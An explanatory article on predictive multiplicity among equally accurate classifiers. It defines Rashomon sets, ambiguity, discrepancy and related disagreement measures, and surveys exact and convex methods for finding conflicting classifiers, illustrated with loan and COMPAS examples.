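# Using disagreement between equally accurate classifiers to find unreliable predictions

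## Equally accurate classifiers with conflicting predictions

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several classifiers are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for some of the same cases. For example, a bank might train two classifiers on its records of past loans and find that each is wrong about one borrower in five, but that they make opposite predictions for a new applicant. Their overall accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either prediction. Some researchers have proposed treating the cases on which equally accurate classifiers disagree as an ambiguous region. A prediction in this region may be worth withholding or passing to a person, though whether this works depends on why the classifiers disagree.

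### Classifiers and their errors

A binary classifier is a rule that takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns one of two labels, usually written +1 and −1. For a loan, the features might be income, age and the number of missed payments. To get such a rule, a developer collects training data, which consists of past cases with their features and true labels, and runs a procedure that looks for a rule that makes few mistakes on them. The share of training cases that the rule gets wrong is its training error. Developers care about how the rule does on new cases, so they commonly keep some labeled cases out of the search. The share of these held-out cases that the rule gets wrong is its test error. The two errors can differ a lot, because a rule flexible enough to memorize its training cases may make almost no mistakes on them and still predict new cases badly.

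A learning procedure searches only a hypothesis class, a family of rules that the developer chooses beforehand. Linear classifiers are a simple and common example. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 if the total passes a threshold. With two features, its boundary is a straight line with one label on each side. Decision trees and neural networks can have more complicated boundaries. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains that even a perfect search returns only the rule with the lowest training error, which will normally not be the rule in the class that does best on the whole population. Training error is only an estimate of the error on the population, so small differences in it may not reflect real differences in accuracy.

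### From conflicting explanations to conflicting predictions

The idea that many models can fit equally well is old, but the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave it the name still used, the Rashomon effect, in the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident in court. The essay's main example is linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. If an analyst wants the best equation that uses only five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman wrote out three imaginary equations of this kind. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, and variable 12 has by far the largest coefficient. Another uses variables 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, so it leaves out variable 12.

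Breiman saw the same thing with other methods. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights on simple three-dimensional data led to 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman worried about explanation, because when two equations fit equally well but rely on different variables, an analyst cannot tell from the fit which variables matter. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that statisticians would therefore not be able to find out which model generated the data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, addressed this problem by studying all the near-optimal models together, which they called a Rashomon set. They reported the range of each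 variable's importance across the set, whereas earlier practice was to report one number from one model.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, shifted the focus from competing explanations to competing predictions. The first do not always lead to the second. For example, two well-separated clusters of points can be divided by a nearly vertical line or a nearly horizontal one. The two lines rely on different features but label every training point the same way. Conflicting predictions matter because many classifiers are now built only to predict, and their predictions affect people. Marx and colleagues give the example of a person who one model predicts will reoffend and an equally good model predicts will not. They suggest that it may be right to ignore the prediction for this person, or even not to deploy a model at all. The topic has since grown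 into a small field. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, found 80 papers on multiplicity in its various forms and classified 35% of them as dealing with conflicting predictions.

### One hundred points and four best classifiers

Marx and colleagues give a small example in which the conflict is as bad as it can be. The data consist of 100 points with two binary features, with 25 points for each of the four combinations of values. The table lists the true label for each combination and the predictions of four linear classifiers, here called A, B, C and D.

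| Features | True label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | **+** |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | **−** | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | **−** | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | **+** | − | − | − |

The bold entries are mistakes. Each classifier gets one combination wrong and so makes 25 errors, and no linear classifier can do better. A linear classifier computes a score and predicts + when the score is positive. The scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the scores at (0, 1) and (1, 0), because each pair uses each weight exactly once. A classifier with no mistakes would need the first sum to be negative or zero and the second to be positive, which is impossible. So every linear classifier gets at least one combination wrong, and it misclassifies all 25 points there because their features are identical.

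All four classifiers are therefore optimal in their class, with 25% error. A is wrong at (1, 1) and B is wrong at (1, 0), so they differ on those two combinations, 50 points in all. Every other pair also differs on two combinations, and so on 50 points. Each row of the table contains both a plus and a minus, so the prediction for every point depends on which classifier is chosen.

More data of the same kind would not break the tie, as all four would go on making the same share of errors. Nor does chance play any part, because the label follows exactly from the features: it is + when just one of them equals 1. Straight lines simply cannot express that rule. (A majority vote among the four classifiers would get all 100 points right, but the vote is no longer a linear classifier.)

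### Rashomon set, ambiguity and discrepancy

To measure conflict in general, take $n$ data points with features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and write $R(h)$ for the share of them that a classifier $h$ gets wrong. Let $h_0$ be the baseline, the classifier that the developer would otherwise deploy, usually the one with the lowest training error in the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. The Rashomon set contains every classifier in the class whose error is at most $\epsilon$ above the baseline's:

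$$S_\epsilon(h_0) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : R(h) \le R(h_0) + \epsilon\}$$

Marx and colleagues call this the $\epsilon$-level set, where $\epsilon$ is the error tolerance. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a classifier may make one more mistake per hundred points than the baseline and still count as equally good.

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero admits only exact ties. Marx and colleagues think this is too strict, because a classifier that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment. They advise making $\epsilon$ large enough that the set probably includes the classifier that would perform best in deployment, for instance by computing a confidence interval for the error on new data. Fisher and colleagues make a related distinction between the Rashomon set in a sample, which an analyst can try to compute, and the one in the whole population, which the analyst would like to know.

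Two measures then describe how much the members of the set conflict. Ambiguity is the share of points whose baseline prediction at least one member contradicts:

$$\alpha_\epsilon(h_0) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{i : \text{some } h \in S_\epsilon(h_0) \text{ has } h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)\}\big|$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of points that meet the condition between them. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other member:

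$$\delta_\epsilon(h_0) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{h \in S_\epsilon(h_0)} \big|\{i : h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)\}\big|$$

Ambiguity counts the points where any classifier conflicts with the baseline, while discrepancy counts only the conflicts from a single classifier, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity. In the 100-point example, with A as the baseline and $\epsilon = 0$, switching to B, C or D changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. For each point, at least one of the three contradicts A, so the ambiguity is 100%.

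Discrepancy is useful to a developer about to replace one model with another, because it gives the share of predictions that would change in the worst case. Ambiguity is the share of people whose label depends on the choice of model. As *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes, it is also the share of cases that would get no automatic prediction if the developer withheld every conflicting one. The two measures can differ widely. On one set of criminal records, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% at a tolerance of 1%.

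Modern neural networks also make conflicting predictions. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random details of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, but ambiguity reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity typically stayed below 20%. They also found that a larger Rashomon set does not necessarily contain more conflict. On their tabular data sets, changing only the order of the data often produced more near-optimal networks than changing the starting weights did, but those networks agreed with one another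 more.

### Why a weak baseline leaves more room for conflict

Marx and colleagues prove a limit on discrepancy, and the proof needs only two steps of counting:

1. Where two binary classifiers give different labels, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of points on which $h$ and $h_0$ differ is at most $R(h_0) + R(h)$.
2. If $h$ belongs to the Rashomon set, then $R(h) \le R(h_0) + \epsilon$, and therefore $\delta_\epsilon(h_0) \le 2R(h_0) + \epsilon$.

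Each time a competing classifier disagrees with the baseline, it either corrects one of the baseline's mistakes or makes a new one. To stay within the tolerance, it must correct nearly as many mistakes as it makes. An accurate baseline has few mistakes to correct, so a competing classifier can change few of its predictions. With a tolerance of 1%, it can change at most 5% of predictions if the baseline errs on 2% of points, and at most 61% if the baseline errs on 30%.

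The discrepancy in the 100-point example equals its limit, twice the baseline's 25% error rate. If the developer allowed a richer class that includes the correct rule and used that rule as the baseline, the limit at $\epsilon = 0$ would fall to zero, and all the conflict on those points would vanish. This is why Marx and colleagues recommend measuring multiplicity from the best baseline available, since otherwise some of the conflict may only reflect a poor fit. Real discrepancies can be far below the limit, though. The limit also does not apply to ambiguity, because different classifiers can contradict the baseline on different points, as the same example shows.

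A high baseline error can have different causes. People with the same features may have different outcomes, or a better rule may exist but was missed because there was too little data or the hypothesis class was too simple.

### Chance and missing knowledge

These two sources of doubt are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, terms that Ganesh and colleagues trace to words for dice and knowledge. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) defines both in terms of the true probability of each label given the features. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in that distribution, which remains even if we know the probabilities exactly. Epistemic uncertainty arises because we don't know them and have to estimate them from data.

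Coin tosses illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Tossing a fair coin a thousand times lets us estimate its chance of heads to within a few percentage points. The outcome of the next toss is still uncertain, and as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, more tosses won't make it easier to predict. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If a coin is possibly bent and has never been tossed, its chance of heads might be 10% or 90%. Our uncertainty about that chance is epistemic, and tossing the coin would reduce it.

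Someone who had to bet on the next toss might give even odds for both coins, so a single probability can hide the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". The bank has the same problem if one applicant resembles thousands of past borrowers, half of whom defaulted, and another resembles nobody in its records. A classifier has to label both applicants, and its labels don't show this difference.

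More data or a better choice of model can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is fixed for a given set of features, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can sometimes separate two groups that overlapped before. They also concede that the distinction may not matter to someone who must decide at once. It matters when that person can refuse to decide, wait or find out more, which are the options that a warning about an unreliable prediction is supposed to provide.

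The definitions of ambiguity and discrepancy count conflicting labels among equally accurate classifiers, but don't identify what causes the conflicts. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) interprets disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. The counts alone don't show whether that interpretation is right, or whether agreement is a sign that the data determine the correct label.

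## How the ambiguous region is defined

Ambiguity and discrepancy describe a whole data set, but a bank that wants to hold back unreliable predictions needs a rule for deciding whether a particular applicant is a disputed case. Some versions of this rule compare predicted labels, and others compare probability scores. Some give a yes or no, while others give a degree of conflict. None of them uses the true label, so the bank can apply any of them before it knows an applicant's outcome.

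Five invented points show where the definitions differ. Suppose the Rashomon set contains only the baseline $h_0$ and three competitors. Each classifier's score for a point is its estimate of the probability that the label is +, and it predicts + if the score is at least 0.5.

| Point | $h_0$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Do any labels conflict? | Is any score at least 0.2 from $h_0$'s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
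| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.08 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes | yes |

### Conflict with the baseline and conflict between any pair

Points 2, 4 and 5 in the table meet Marx and colleagues' condition for ambiguity, which is that at least one classifier contradicts the baseline.

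Ali and colleagues give the baseline no special role. In their text, a point is ambiguous if any classifier in the set conflicts with any other. Their printed formula says something different, because it uses the symbol ∀, "for all", where the text means "for some". Read literally, it makes a point ambiguous only if every pair of classifiers disagrees about it. With two possible labels this can't happen once the set has three members, since two of the three must share a label. Even point 4, where the classifiers split evenly, would not qualify. (The slip makes no difference in the paper's opening example, which has only two classifiers and therefore only one pair.) The formula that matches the text is

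$$A_\epsilon = \{x : \text{there exist } h, h' \in S_\epsilon(h_0) \text{ with } h(x) \neq h'(x)\}$$

This set is the ambiguous region. As long as the baseline belongs to the Rashomon set, it contains exactly the points on which some classifier contradicts the baseline:

1. If a classifier contradicts $h_0$ at a point, it and $h_0$ are a pair that disagrees there.
2. If two classifiers disagree with each other, $h_0$ can't agree with both, so at least one of them contradicts $h_0$.

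The argument works for any number of labels. The set defined by Marx and colleagues always includes the baseline, because the error limit for the set is the baseline's own error plus $\epsilon$. Apicella and colleagues can therefore define ambiguity as the share of held-out cases that receive different predictions, without mentioning a baseline, and still count the same kind of case.

In practice the baseline may not be in the set, for example when a bank compares the old model it still uses with new ones that are all clearly more accurate. Without $h_0$, the other three classifiers all predict − at point 5, so no pair disagrees and the pairwise definition doesn't flag the point. The baseline definition still flags it, as the bank would want, because every new model predicts the opposite label to the one the bank is about to use. The baseline definition also flags every point that the pairwise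 definition flags, because the second step of the argument doesn't require the baseline to be in the set.

### The region of disagreement in active learning

The same region has a longer history in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which cases people should label, because labels are expensive. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach. The algorithm keeps a version space, the set of classifiers that the labels collected so far have not ruled out. It then picks a random point to be labeled from the disagreement region, which contains every point on which two classifiers in the version space differ. Most of these methods descend from an algorithm called CAL, which David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published in 1994.

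Replacing the version space with the Rashomon set turns the disagreement region into the ambiguous region. When labels are noisy, a single mistake is not enough reason to discard a classifier, so the algorithm that Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose discards one once its estimated error exceeds another's by a certain margin, and it halves the margin every round. The classifiers left after each round are therefore a Rashomon set with a shrinking tolerance. In active learning, the region shows where a new label would help, whereas the bank would use it to decide which predictions to withhold.

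The limit on discrepancy does not limit ambiguity by itself, but active learning also offers a way to do that. For a given share $r$, the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most $r$ of the points have a disagreement region, which covers some share of the points. The disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio of the region's share to $r$. For example, suppose every classifier in the class approves applicants above some income cut-off. If a classifier differs from the best one on at most 5% of applicants, then at most 5% of applicants fall between the two cut-offs. Its cut-off can be higher or lower than the best one's, so the region covers at most 10% of applicants, and the coefficient is 2.

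If the baseline is the best classifier in its class, ambiguity is at most the disagreement coefficient times the limit on discrepancy, $2R(h_0) + \epsilon$. With a 2% error rate and a 1% tolerance, the income cut-offs allow a discrepancy of at most 5% and an ambiguity of at most 10%. The coefficient can be much larger for richer classes. Katz-Samuels and colleagues construct a case in which it grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of points. Ambiguity can then be large even though no single competitor changes many predictions.

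### Conflicting scores

Two classifiers can assign the same label to every point and still estimate very different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* illustrates this with 400 points and two models that perform almost equally well. The models make the same yes-or-no prediction for every point, but for one point the first model estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second 40%. If that point represented a loan applicant, a lender that sets interest rates by risk would offer very different rates depending on the model.

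The paper therefore defines a viable prediction range for each point, which runs from the lowest to the highest score that any classifier in the Rashomon set gives it. (Not every value in between need be attainable.) A point counts as conflicting if its score can move at least $\delta$ away from the baseline's:

$$\max_{g \in S_\epsilon(g_0)} |g(x) - g_0(x)| \ge \delta$$

Here $g$ is a classifier that returns a score, and performance may be a measure other than the error rate, such as how well the scores rank people by risk. The share of points that meet the condition is the $(\epsilon, \delta)$-ambiguity. The right $\delta$ depends on the application, since a difference of five percentage points may matter only in some settings.

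With $\delta = 0.2$, this definition flags points 3, 4 and 5 in the table. It adds point 3, where the labels never conflict, and leaves out point 2, where they do but the scores only range from 0.48 to 0.53. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) argues that comparing labels overstates the conflict when scores are this close, because 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly the same estimate. This is a fair objection if someone is going to read the score. But if the bank lends whenever the score reaches 0.5, the applicant at point 2 gets the loan under three of the models and is refused under the fourth. The paper recommends measuring conflict in both scores and labels.

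The baseline and pairwise definitions are no longer equivalent when applied to scores. If the baseline gives 0.70 and two competitors give 0.55 and 0.85, each competitor is 0.15 from the baseline, but they are 0.30 from each other, so a threshold of $\delta = 0.2$ marks the case as ambiguous only under the pairwise definition. The gap between two competitors can be up to twice the largest distance from the baseline, so comparing results requires checking which definition each $\delta$ refers to.

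### Counting the dissenters

All these definitions consider only whether a conflict exists, so a point where one classifier in a thousand disagrees counts as much as a point where the classifiers split evenly. Hsu and Calmon describe an extreme case with 1,000 points and a tolerance of 0.001, which allows one mistake. Suppose the baseline makes no mistakes, and the hypothesis class is rich enough to contain, for each point, a classifier that is wrong only there. All 1,000 of these classifiers belong to the Rashomon set, so every point is in the ambiguous region and ambiguity is 100%. Yet only one of these classifiers disagrees with the baseline at each point, and replacing the baseline with any of them would change only one prediction. Katz-Samuels and colleagues similarly object that, in active learning, sampling evenly from the disagreement region ignores that some of its points are much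 more informative than others.

Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods*, proposed a measure called obscurity for this reason. For a single point, it is the share of the Rashomon set that contradicts the baseline:

$$\gamma_\epsilon(x) = \frac{\big|\{h \in S_\epsilon(h_0) : h(x) \neq h_0(x)\}\big|}{|S_\epsilon(h_0)|}$$

Cavus and Biecek average this over all points to get one number for a data set. Their total includes the baseline, which can't differ from itself, so obscurity is always below 1. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (Cavus, 2026) leaves the baseline out and divides by the number of other classifiers. This raises the obscurity at point 5 from 3/4 to 1, but the difference hardly matters in a set of hundreds of classifiers.

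It matters more whether one counts disagreement with the baseline or with the majority. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) describes obscurity as the number of models that disagree with the majority, which can differ from the number that disagree with the baseline. At point 5, three of the four classifiers disagree with the baseline, but only the baseline disagrees with the majority.

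Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the majority version the conflict ratio. If $n_1$ classifiers in the set predict one label and $n_0$ predict the other, it is

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1}$$

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. It has been proposed as a way for providers to meet the European Union's requirement that they report how high-risk systems perform for specific people. A related measure is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level. When that level is zero, this share is the ordinary ambiguity, and raising the level first excludes the people for whom only a few models disagree with the rest. The conflict ratio measures how much the models disagree about a case, regardless of which model a bank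 uses. If the bank has already deployed $h_0$, obscurity is more useful because it also shows when most of the other models disagree with $h_0$.

### Agreement between two randomly chosen classifiers

A third way to count votes is to ask how often two classifiers agree. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, call this probability self-consistency. To estimate it, they train $B$ classifiers on different random samples of the training data. If $B_0$ of them predict one label for a point and $B_1$ predict the other, then

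$$\widehat{SC}(x) = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The fraction is the share of pairs that disagree. There are $B(B-1)$ ways to pick a first and then a second classifier, and in $2B_0B_1$ of them the two classifiers assign different labels. When $B$ is large and a share $p$ of the classifiers is in the minority, self-consistency is close to $1 - 2p(1-p)$. It falls from 1 for a unanimous vote to 0.5 for an even split, and puts points in the same order as the conflict ratio. When $B$ is small, it can drop below 0.5, as at point 4, where it would be 1/3.

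Cooper and colleagues tried this with 101 random forests, classifiers that each combine many decision trees, on a widely used set of criminal records called COMPAS. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that more than about 18% of the forests gave a different prediction from the majority. For nearly a quarter of people, the forests were split almost evenly. Cooper and colleagues then used self-consistency to decide when to abstain from making a prediction.

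Cooper and colleagues define self-consistency for a training procedure, not for the Rashomon set. The procedure may never produce some of the classifiers in the Rashomon set, and it may produce others that are too inaccurate to belong there. A self-consistency of 1 means that the procedure's classifiers agree, but an equally accurate classifier that the procedure would not produce could still disagree with them.

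### Rashomon capacity

Obscurity and self-consistency use only the class each classifier predicts. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, object that such measures discard information about the classifiers' confidence. Their measure combines the average score's distance from the threshold with how much each classifier's output varies when the input changes slightly. Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity uses an idea from information theory to measure how far apart the classifiers' scores are.

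In that theory, a sender chooses one of several inputs, and a noisy channel turns it into an output with probabilities that depend on the input. The receiver sees only the output and tries to work out the input. The channel's capacity is the average information, in bits, that the output carries about the input when the sender uses each input in the proportion that maximizes this average.

To apply this to a point $x$, let the inputs be the classifiers in the Rashomon set. The sender picks a classifier, and the channel draws a label using that classifier's scores as probabilities. If all the classifiers give the same scores, the label gives no information about which one the sender picked, so the capacity is zero. If one classifier is certain of + and another is certain of −, the label identifies which of the two the sender picked, so the capacity is one bit. If the two classifiers give +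 scores of 0.8 and 0.2, a + label makes the first classifier more likely but not certain, so the capacity is between zero and one bit.

The formula needs a measure of how far one set of odds $p$ is from another, $q$. Hsu and Calmon use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 (p_k / q_k)$, which sums over the possible labels and is zero when the two sets of odds are the same. For a finite Rashomon set the capacity $C$ and the Rashomon capacity $m$ are

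$$C(x) = \max_{w}\, \min_{q} \sum_{h} w_h\, D\big(h(x) \,\|\, q\big), \qquad m(x) = 2^{C(x)}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of probabilities that classifier $h$ gives to the labels, and the weight $w_h$ is how often the sender picks $h$. The list $q$ is the center of the classifiers' lists, and for any given weights the best center is their weighted average. The sum is the average distance of the lists from the center, and the weights are chosen to make it as large as possible. The quantity $2^C$ converts bits into something like a number of competing labels. It is 1 if all the classifiers give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of labels if each label has a classifier that is certain of it.

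At point 4, the scores run from 0.2 to 0.8. The two extremes get equal weight, so the center is 0.5. The distance from 0.8 to the center is $0.8\log_2 1.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.28$ bits, and by symmetry the distance from 0.2 is the same. The Rashomon capacity is therefore $2^{0.28} \approx 1.21$.

Rashomon capacity can be small even when scores differ widely. On a scale that goes up to 2, scores of 0.5 and 0.1 give a value of only about 1.11 by the formula, although Hsu and Calmon's appendix lists it as 1.3. Hsu and Calmon warn that large differences can produce small values, and suggest that anything above 1.1 may already be significant. When they trained 1,000 neural networks on the COMPAS records and kept the near-optimal ones, one 49-year-old received scores from 0.27 to 0.89. The formula gives a Rashomon capacity of only about 1.24 for that range.

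Hsu and Calmon also prove that the capacity at a point can be determined from at most as many classifiers as there are labels, however many classifiers the set contains. With two labels, these are the classifiers with the lowest and highest scores, so Rashomon capacity depends only on the two ends of the viable prediction range.

### How much each classifier should count

The next table gives the graded scores for the same five points. Self-consistency requires treating the four classifiers as the output of one training procedure.

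| Point | Obscurity | Conflict ratio | Self-consistency | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.05 |

Obscurity ranks point 5 as the most contested, while the other measures rank point 4 first. Rashomon capacity ranks point 3, which gets the same label from every classifier, above point 2, which does not, and it puts them second and last. Hsu and Calmon remark that ambiguity is the share of points whose capacity is above zero bits. This is true if capacity is computed from the predicted labels, treated as scores of 0 and 1. With the raw scores, all five points would count as ambiguous.

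The measures also weight the classifiers differently. Obscurity and the conflict ratio weight them all equally, which makes both measures sensitive to duplicates. If the bank trained six more models nearly identical to $h_2$, the obscurity at point 4 would fall from 2/4 to 2/10. For an infinite set, such as all linear classifiers within the tolerance, the share of classifiers that disagree is undefined until someone chooses how to weight them. Self-consistency weights each classifier by how often the training procedure produces it, so changing the procedure can change the self-consistency for the same person.

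Rashomon capacity avoids this choice by using the worst-case weights for each point. But it has the same weakness as the yes-or-no region, because a single extreme classifier among a thousand can determine the value. If the weights are fixed in advance, the same formula gives mutual information, which some researchers use to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The yes-or-no region needs no weights, and for some purposes one disagreeing model is enough. Cavus points out that a person is exposed to cherry-picking if even one equally accurate model would change their label. Someone who wanted to refuse an applicant could deploy that model and truthfully report that it was as accurate as the others.

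## How the disagreeing classifiers are found

A lender that wants to refuse an applicant using a model as accurate as the others first has to find such a model, and so does a bank that wants to know which of its predictions are contested. Neither can try every linear classifier, because there are infinitely many, and Apicella and colleagues note that computing the exact Rashomon set of a neural network is generally intractable. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) group the available methods by whether they list the whole set, sample from it or search it for classifiers with a particular property. Different methods can find ambiguous regions of very different sizes in the same data.

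### Exact search for linear classifiers

Marx and colleagues can tell whether a point is in the ambiguous region without finding the whole Rashomon set. They look for the most accurate classifier that gives the point the opposite label to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is wrong on 30% of cases, and the best classifier that flips a certain borrower's label is wrong on 30.6%. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, that classifier belongs to the Rashomon set, so the borrower is in the ambiguous region. If the best such classifier were wrong on 32%, every classifier that flips the label would exceed the tolerance, and the borrower would be outside the region.

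The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the baseline $h_0$, the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes.
2. For each training point $x_k$, fit $g_k$, the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes among those that give $x_k$ the opposite label to $h_0$.
3. Record how much higher the error of $g_k$ is than the baseline's.
4. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, count the points for which this difference is at most $\epsilon$. Their share is the ambiguity.

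The last step requires no new fitting, so one round of fitting gives the ambiguity at every tolerance. In the 100-point example, the difference in error is zero for every point, so the ambiguity is 100% even at a tolerance of zero.

The hard part is minimizing the number of mistakes. A small change in a classifier's weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so a search procedure gets no hint about which direction to move in. Marx and colleagues therefore write the second step as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. In slightly simplified form, it is

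$$\min_{w,\,l}\ \sum_{i=1}^n l_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad M l_i \ge \tau - y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)\ \text{ for every } i, \qquad -h_0(x_k)\,(w \cdot x_k) \ge \tau$$

Here $w \cdot x_i$ is the score of point $i$, with the threshold included among the weights $w$, and each $l_i$ must be 0 or 1. $\tau$ is tiny, such as 0.0001, and $M$ is large. If the score of point $i$ has the wrong sign, the right side of the first constraint is positive and $l_i$ must be 1, so the sum counts the mistakes. The second constraint forces the score of $x_k$ to have the opposite sign to the baseline's prediction. It uses only the features of $x_k$, so a bank could run the same search for a new applicant whose outcome it doesn't know yet.

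A second program finds the discrepancy by searching for the classifier that agrees with the baseline on as few points as possible without exceeding the tolerance. The classifier stays within the tolerance if its new mistakes outnumber the baseline mistakes it corrects by at most $\epsilon n$. Marx and colleagues solve this program again for each tolerance, starting from the previous solution.

Software for such problems uses a method called branch and bound. It divides the possible solutions into branches, works out the fewest mistakes that any classifier in a branch could make, and discards the branch if the best classifier found so far makes no more mistakes than that. The solver keeps track of the error of the best classifier it has found and a lower limit on the error of any classifier. When the two are equal, that classifier is provably optimal. If time runs out first, a point is still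 certainly ambiguous if the best classifier found for it is within the tolerance, and certainly not ambiguous if the lower limit is above the tolerance. The remaining points are undecided, and counting none or all of them as ambiguous gives a lower and an upper bound on the ambiguity.

Marx and colleagues applied these programs to eight sets of American criminal records. They allowed up to six hours to fit the baseline and up to six more to compute each measure. Ambiguity at a tolerance of 1% ranged from 4% to 53%. The 44% ambiguity and 17% discrepancy reported earlier come from one of these sets, a version of COMPAS with 5,380 cases, used to predict rearrest for any crime. For one person in that set, the baseline predicted rearrest, while another linear classifier with the same 32.7% training error and 33.4% test error predicted no rearrest.

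Six hours works out to about five seconds per training case in this data set, and about a quarter of a second per training case in the largest of the eight, which has more than 114,000 cases.

### Convex substitutes

Ali and colleagues tried the integer programs on their own version of COMPAS and on records of police stops in New York, and had no results after several hours. They note that the programs are especially slow when features can take many values, whereas Marx and colleagues had converted every feature to yes or no. Ali and colleagues proposed faster searches that minimize the logistic loss instead of the number of mistakes. This loss is a smooth penalty that grows as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. It is also convex, so if the constraints are convex too, a solver that keeps reducing the loss will reach its lowest possible value.

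The flip constraint is already convex, because it only requires one score, a weighted sum of features, to have a particular sign. Ali and colleagues fit one classifier for each training point, as in the exact search, but choose the classifier with the lowest logistic loss among those that satisfy the constraint.

For discrepancy they need a convex way to reward disagreement. Let $d_\theta(x)$ be the new classifier's score, which is positive on one side of its boundary, negative on the other and larger in size further away. Let $d_{best}(x)$ be the baseline's score. The constraint is

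$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max\big(0,\; d_\theta(x_i)\, d_{best}(x_i)\big) \le b$$

If both classifiers put a point on the same side, the product is positive and adds to the sum. If they put it on opposite sides, the product is negative and the maximum replaces it with zero. For example, scores of 2 and 1.5 add 3 to the sum, while scores of 2 and −0.5 add nothing. Lowering the limit $b$ therefore favors classifiers that label more points differently from the baseline. But $b$ controls the number of changed labels only indirectly, because shrinking all the new classifier's weights also lowers the sum without changing any label. Ali and colleagues train 1,000 classifiers with different values of $b$ and keep those whose accuracy on separate validation data is within $\epsilon$ of the baseline's.

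Both constraints also work for kernel classifiers, which can have curved boundaries. A kernel $k(x_i, x)$ measures how similar a case $x$ is to a training case $x_i$, and the score is a weighted sum of these similarities, $\sum_i \beta_i y_i k(x_i, x)$. The score is still linear in the unknown weights $\beta_i$, so the constraints stay convex. The integer programs of Marx and colleagues handle only linear classifiers.

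Ali and colleagues compared the exact and convex searches on 10,000 artificial points with two features. The table shows the ambiguity each search found.

| Tolerance | Discrepancy search, exact | Discrepancy search, convex | Flip search, exact | Flip search, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16% | 16% | 28% | 26% |
| 5% | 19% | 17% | 38% | 36% |
| 9% | 24% | 20% | 56% | 51% |

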